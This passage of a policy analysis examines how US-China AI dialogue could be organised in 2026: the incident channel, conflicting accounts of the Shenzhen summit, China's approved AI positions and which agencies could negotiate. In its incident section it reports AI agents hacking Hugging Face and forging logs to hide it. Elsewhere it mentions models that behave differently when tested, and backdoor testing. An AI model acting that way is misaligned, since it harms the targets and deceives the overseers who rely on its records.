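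The MFA still spoke publicly about AI. It published China's account of the September agreement, according to EconoTimes. On 16 November, a reporter asked Mao about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups in the field, China News Service reported. This was a standard Chinese position, and she did not refer the reporter to anyone else.

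Most likely, the MFA still speaks for China on AI in general, while economic officials organise the meetings with Washington. The October answer is fairly good evidence that the MFA did not control the meeting schedule. It is much weaker evidence about who approves China's positions, because the CFAC could still review what He Lifeng may offer even if the commerce ministry arranges the meetings.

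### Two accounts of the agreements

The table compares what American and Chinese officials have said in public about the dialogue.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| General scope | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Specific topics | Testing before release, human judgement in command, incident alerts | Only the incident channel |
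| Military use, after Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in military decisions | No mention; AI should always remain under human control |

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Beijing has kept using "artificial intelligence", and the MFA later described the new term as an American choice that it respected. Washington seems to have presented its own preference here as a joint decision. The name itself is trivial, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about Washington's other reports of what Xi accepted.

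China's list of topics may be shorter because Bessent was describing American hopes when he said he "expected" the two sides to discuss testing and human judgement. Alternatively, Chinese officials may have had the same topics in mind but avoided publishing them until the CAC and other agencies had agreed on what to say.

Yuyuan Tantian's post gives some idea of what Chinese negotiators might want, although it is not an official agenda. It lists three possible subjects: common standards for classifying and grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework that gives more countries a voice. Only incident reporting clearly matches Bessent's list. Agreeing on grades of risk could make a later exchange on testing easier, but it would let the two governments discuss definitions before anyone had to show how a Chinese model had performed.

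Pre-release testing can be discussed publicly in China. In a Caixin commentary, the scholar Abiri argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the logical next question is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The commentary does not commit any ministry to that view.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ on a more serious matter, which is how many military decisions the agreement covers. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the same interview, he described the agreement as covering the launch of any "major military operation". The first description would include decisions as small as choosing a target for one drone, many of which the last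 would exclude.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi saying the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Chinese leaders, including Ding in April and Wang Yi in October, had already used similar language about AI in general.

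Xi may have agreed to the military point in private and left it out of the public account, perhaps because the armed forces had not cleared any wording. It is at least as likely that Xi repeated the general principle and Bessent gave it a military meaning. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms it, the understanding is an American report of what Xi said, and a Chinese negotiator could not safely treat it as approved policy.

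### Who would send an alert?

The incident channel is the most concrete result of 2026, but the governments have published almost nothing about how it would operate. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either country should do after receiving an alert. According to Yuyuan Tantian's post, the two sides also need to agree on how quickly to report, which information to share, and what happens if one of them fails to do so.

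The channel's purpose is easier to agree on than its authority. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a technical accident could look like an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the same point before the May summit when she proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents. The idea had support among Chinese experts before Bessent took it up in New York.

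A case from July shows why it is hard to define which incidents the two governments should report to each other. Nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and forged logs to hide it. Washington would have had no reason to tell Beijing if the channel covers only incidents that threaten the other country. A rule covering any serious loss of control would have required a report, but Washington could not have passed on a warning before OpenAI gave it one, and OpenAI and outside researchers described the case publicly only in late August.

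In China, too, the laboratory would probably notice first. It might tell the CAC, the industry ministry or the police, depending on what had happened, and the state security ministry might want to check whether an alert would expose a weakness. Someone would then have to contact the Americans. The commerce ministry has been running the trade talks, but it has no obvious reason to keep technical staff on duty at night for an AI emergency. The MFA has experience of urgent contact with foreign governments but would depend on other agencies for the facts.

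An alert to Washington about a Chinese model would almost certainly count as a major matter, on which officials normally have to ask for instructions. Waiting for instructions each time could delay the warning until after the damage was done, so the leadership would need to decide in advance which officials may send alerts without asking, and about what. He Lifeng is senior enough to request that permission from Xi. But most of the officials who would use it work in agencies he does not oversee, and their own superiors would also have to agree.

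## Which AI positions have already been cleared, and what can be agreed within them?

China's leaders have publicly approved several general positions on AI, including that it should stay under human control, that its risks require testing, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for global rules. Within these positions, a ministry delegation could probably accept statements of principle, exchanges on testing methods, and contact points. Binding capability thresholds, inspections, and limits on training would need new approval because they go beyond what the leadership has publicly endorsed. This distinction is inferred from published texts, since Chinese delegations keep their instructions secret.

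### The approved texts

A submission by China (2025) to a UN science commission includes the full text of Beijing's main documents on global AI governance. The table lists two of them, along with the other positions that the top leadership has approved. The last column is a judgement based on who approved each text and whom it binds.

| Position | Who issued it | Wording on safety | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
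| Central Committee decision, July 2024 | Full meeting of the Central Committee | "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" | Highest at home |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi Jinping, for China | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Highest in diplomacy |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi, as reported by Xinhua | "safe, reliable, and under effective control" | High, but guidance and not a decision |
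| World AI Cooperation Organization, signed July 2026 | Chinese government, with other founding states | "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction" | High, but narrow |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | World AI Conference in Shanghai | "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" | Medium |

The Central Committee's decision ranks first because every ministry's Party group has to follow it. Its phrase on AI concerns regulation inside China, so a negotiator could cite it as proof that Beijing intends to regulate AI, but not as an offer to another government.

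For diplomats, the 2023 Initiative matters more. Xi still treats it as a personal project, telling the Shanghai conference, "I proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). No official is likely to get into trouble for repeating it. Besides human control, it endorses testing based on level of risk and joint efforts to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI. It also commits China to positions that make a deal with Washington harder. In it, Beijing claims an equal right for all countries to develop AI, favours open-source release, and opposes "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice means American export controls.

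### The April 2025 study session

At a study session, the Politburo hears a lecture from an expert and then a speech from Xi, but it doesn't adopt a policy. The lecturer on 25 April 2025 was Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, which translates Xinhua's report.

Most of Xi's speech was about catching up. He admitted that China had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and called for concentrated effort on advanced chips and foundational software. In a shorter passage on risk near the end, he called for faster work on AI laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

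Xi was speaking to Chinese officials, so the passage was an instruction about domestic policy. But in July 2026 he recommended nearly the same list of systems to foreign governments at the Shanghai conference. A Chinese diplomat can now propose talks on early warning and emergency response as Xi's own idea, which would have been harder in 2024.

### The action plan and the new organisation

The 2025 Action Plan has less authority because it was issued in the name of a conference, but it is more detailed. Point 10 covers risk testing and emergency response, and the Chinese version refers directly to sharing information about threats, while the English is vaguer. Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". That phrase could be useful to an American negotiator, although it appears in a passage about helping developing countries and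 Beijing may never have meant it for the United States.

China's earlier plan for AI capacity-building, from September 2024, is more useful on testing. In it, China declared itself ready to "actively share policies and technical practices in AI testing, evaluation, certification, and regulation". China made this offer in its own name rather than through a conference. The offer was to other countries, "especially fellow developing countries", so it could include the United States but was not aimed at it.

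Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the July 2025 conference, according to Fudan University, and Xi promoted it that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Wang Yi signing for China, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records more signatures two weeks later, including Iran's and Vietnam's.

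Beijing took only a year to go from a proposal to a signed international agreement, so the clearance process can move quickly when the leadership wants a result. The AI cooperation organisation offers little to talks with Washington. Its published aims are general, and in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls it a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was friendlier, calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

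China keeps adding to its approved wording on AI. The 2026 conference produced two more action plans, one on cooperation and one on ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The CAC also released an initiative on governing AI agents.

### What the technical framework adds

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) is far more specific about extreme risks than anything in the table, since it names loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

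The Framework came from the CAC's standards committee and another technical body. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat it as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, which does not amount to a position of the Central Committee. A Chinese diplomat could present the document as an example of good work, but could not accept an American proposal simply because it matched a category in the Framework.

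The Framework has more influence at home. Sheehan reports that its list of risks now guides batches of new technical standards, many of them led by the standards committee's new working group on AI safety. Officials could therefore build much of the Framework into Chinese practice even if no leader has endorsed it as a foreign policy position.

The committee issued version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the framework series as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Initiative. Officials often justify technical work by tying it to a leader's slogan, and a negotiator could justify a proposal on testing the same way.

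央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) includes comments on the new version from two officials, who gave an unusually practical account of Chinese testing. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the CAC, said China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure how well a model's safeguards work. Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped draft the text, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks, and spot checks by regulators. Chinese officials who can admit such gaps to state media can probably discuss them with foreign specialists too.

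### Loss of control reaches Xi's speeches

The gap between the Framework and the leaders' statements narrowed in July 2026. Xi said near the end of his Shanghai speech, in the Chinese text, that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control (*shikong*) must be improved. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the idea in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

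Arcesati doubts that Xi means the same thing by "controllability" as AI safety researchers, who worry that a highly capable system might pursue goals its developers never intended. In Chinese policy, the term can refer to political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, was about preserving human judgement and power in a wider sense.

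Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real but modest change in Chinese leaders' attitude to the safety of the underlying models. She thinks they treated it as a distant problem while those models lagged, and have become more open to the subject as the models approach the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic.

Whatever Xi meant by the term, Chinese officials can now use it in front of foreigners. Weapons misuse has not been cleared to the same extent. The 2023 Initiative refers to terrorists misusing AI, and Xi's 2026 speech refers to malicious use, but neither names biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

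### What a delegation could accept

The next table sorts possible American proposals by how much approval they would probably need. All of it is inference. Even where the principle is approved, a formal text would have to go through the ministries' clearance sequence, though it should face fewer objections.

| Proposal | Nearest approved position | Approval probably needed |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that AI must stay under human control | 2023 Initiative; Xi in 2026 | Little |
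| Cooperation against terrorist misuse | 2023 Initiative | Little for the principle |
| Exchange of testing methods | 2024 capacity-building plan; 2025 Action Plan | CAC consent on content |
| Contact points for AI incidents | Agreed by Xi and Trump in September 2026 | Little for the contacts; more for rules on alerts |
| Common grades of risk | 2023 Initiative, in general terms | Ministries could discuss them, but not adopt them |
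| Binding capability thresholds | None | Top leadership |
| Inspection of laboratories or data centres | None | Top leadership, over likely security objections |
| Limits on training | None; conflicts with the equal right to develop AI | Top leadership |

Contact points are the safest item because the leaders have already agreed to them. A ministry could name an office and a telephone number under that agreement, but Beijing would have to decide what must be reported.

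An exchange of testing methods is nearly as safe, provided it covers only methods. The two sides could compare how they test whether a model will help someone attack a computer network. If they compared results for a named Chinese model, the security ministries would have reason to object.

The phrase "human control" is easy for China to accept, but its scope is hard to interpret. The 2023 Initiative uses it in a passage about developers and testing, while a separate passage on military AI calls only for a "prudent and responsible attitude". This makes it harder to read China's standard language as a promise about the armed forces. AsiaOne quoted Scott Bessent claiming roughly such a promise after the Shenzhen summit. The one clear military commitment, on nuclear weapons, required a separate sentence in Lima.

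The United States and China could easily issue a joint statement against terrorist misuse of AI, but open-source models could make further agreement difficult. Bessent wants to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and the Initiative supports that aim. But anyone can download an open-source model, including terrorists, and both the Initiative and Xi's 2026 speech favour open source. A Chinese promise to stop releasing the strongest models openly would contradict Xi. Arcesati notes media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open-source models, so this position could change, although possibly for competitive reasons.

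Limits on training are the furthest from approved policy. Beijing has spent three years defending every country's right to develop AI, and its officials would see such limits as an attempt to preserve an American lead. Xi could still agree to them, as he did on a different subject in the Lima statement, but no delegation could agree without prior permission.

Binding rules would also meet resistance in Washington. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two leaders' positions on the day they met in Shenzhen. Beijing will not want a bilateral deal to look like a substitute for the UN. Asked in September whether the US dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global governance, spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Beijing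 Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Matching subjects to agencies

Sheehan proposes that the United States take each subject to the Chinese agency that handles it. The CAC and the bodies under it would discuss mandatory testing. The NDRC would cover AI policy as a whole, the science ministry the long-term direction of the technology, and the industry ministry practical applications and industrial standards. The foreign ministry and the CFAC would handle multilateral governance. Sheehan thinks the NDRC would be a sensible choice to lead the delegation, given its coordinating role and its ties to He Lifeng.

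Sheehan would also like more Party commissions to attend, as the CFAC did in Geneva, because they hold the real political power. The argument is sound, but Sheehan's plan would already include two of them, since the CAC and the science ministry serve as their offices. He Lifeng runs the office of a third. The National Security Commission would be the important absentee. Its members could block an exchange on testing and have the least reason to meet Americans.

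Sheehan has modest hopes for what such a delegation would agree. He expects the most important safety measures to be domestic, and doubts that either country will act because the other has promised to. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, he suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, assess models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and build sandboxes (isolated test environments) that would really contain them, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

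None of this requires either side to accept a limit, so it fits well within China's approved positions. But it would not help much if the main danger is a race in which neither country will slow down alone. To address that danger, the two governments would need the reciprocal promises that Sheehan considers unlikely and that Chinese ministries cannot make.

Other speakers at the event also favoured small steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start by exchanging limited information about incidents, including cases that are already public. This would suit Chinese negotiators, because discussing a published case reveals no secrets. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it was too early for arms control talks because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred to begin with standards,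 principles and guidelines.

### Technical and political channels

The Asia Society puts less weight on choosing the right agency because it finds none in China with both the technical skill and the authority. It expects a layered arrangement in which expert bodies would discuss evaluation under political supervision, and the two governments would add narrow confidence-building measures on dangers both already recognise, starting with cyber and biological misuse. Loss of control and self-improving AI would come later, if at all.

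The Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be an easier early subject than cyber security. Neither government wants knowledge of these weapons to spread to third parties, whereas Chinese hacking of American infrastructure has made cyber talks especially sensitive. But weapons misuse appears in the technical Framework and not in the leaders' texts, so Chinese specialists would need a signal from their superiors before they could say much.

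For the technical layer, the Asia Society recommends that Washington get to know China's AI safety experts rather than deal only with official bodies. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have signed statements with Western scientists on red lines, meaning things AI should never do. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The Asia Society would see it as a good sign if Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing, joined the Chinese team.

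These experts can say more than a ministry can, which makes them useful for trying out ideas but also easy to misread. Yao's signature on a red line does not mean that the CAC or the Politburo accepts it, and the Asia Society stresses that none of the experts has formal negotiating authority.

### What Washington cannot arrange

Both proposals depend on Beijing's choices. As Sheehan acknowledges, the United States does not pick its counterparts or set the agenda alone, and China will have its own views on which Americans should attend. Washington could ask for officials from the CAC and get officials from the foreign ministry instead. It can probably best influence whom Beijing sends through the agenda, because an agreement to spend a day on testing methods would give Beijing a reason to send someone who understands them.

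The officials with the most power may make poor counterparts. The CAC's work is mainly domestic and ideological, although it hosts an annual internet conference in Wuzhen and dealt often with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when those companies still hoped to enter China. The security ministries may have even less interest in talking with foreigners. A commission official who attended reluctantly might contribute nothing to the discussion and only send a warning to colleagues in Beijing.

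Adding agencies to a delegation also makes agreement harder, because each one brings its own superiors and objections. A delegation from the foreign ministry alone can deliver little, but one with eight agencies may struggle to agree on an opening statement. Separate working groups would reduce this problem by letting the CAC's specialists meet American testers without waiting for an agreement on chips.

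The American side would also have to change. According to the Asia Society, US officials, including those from the government's testing centre, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety experts, even at international meetings that both attended. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions with testing expertise, is on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. When Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, people in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology.
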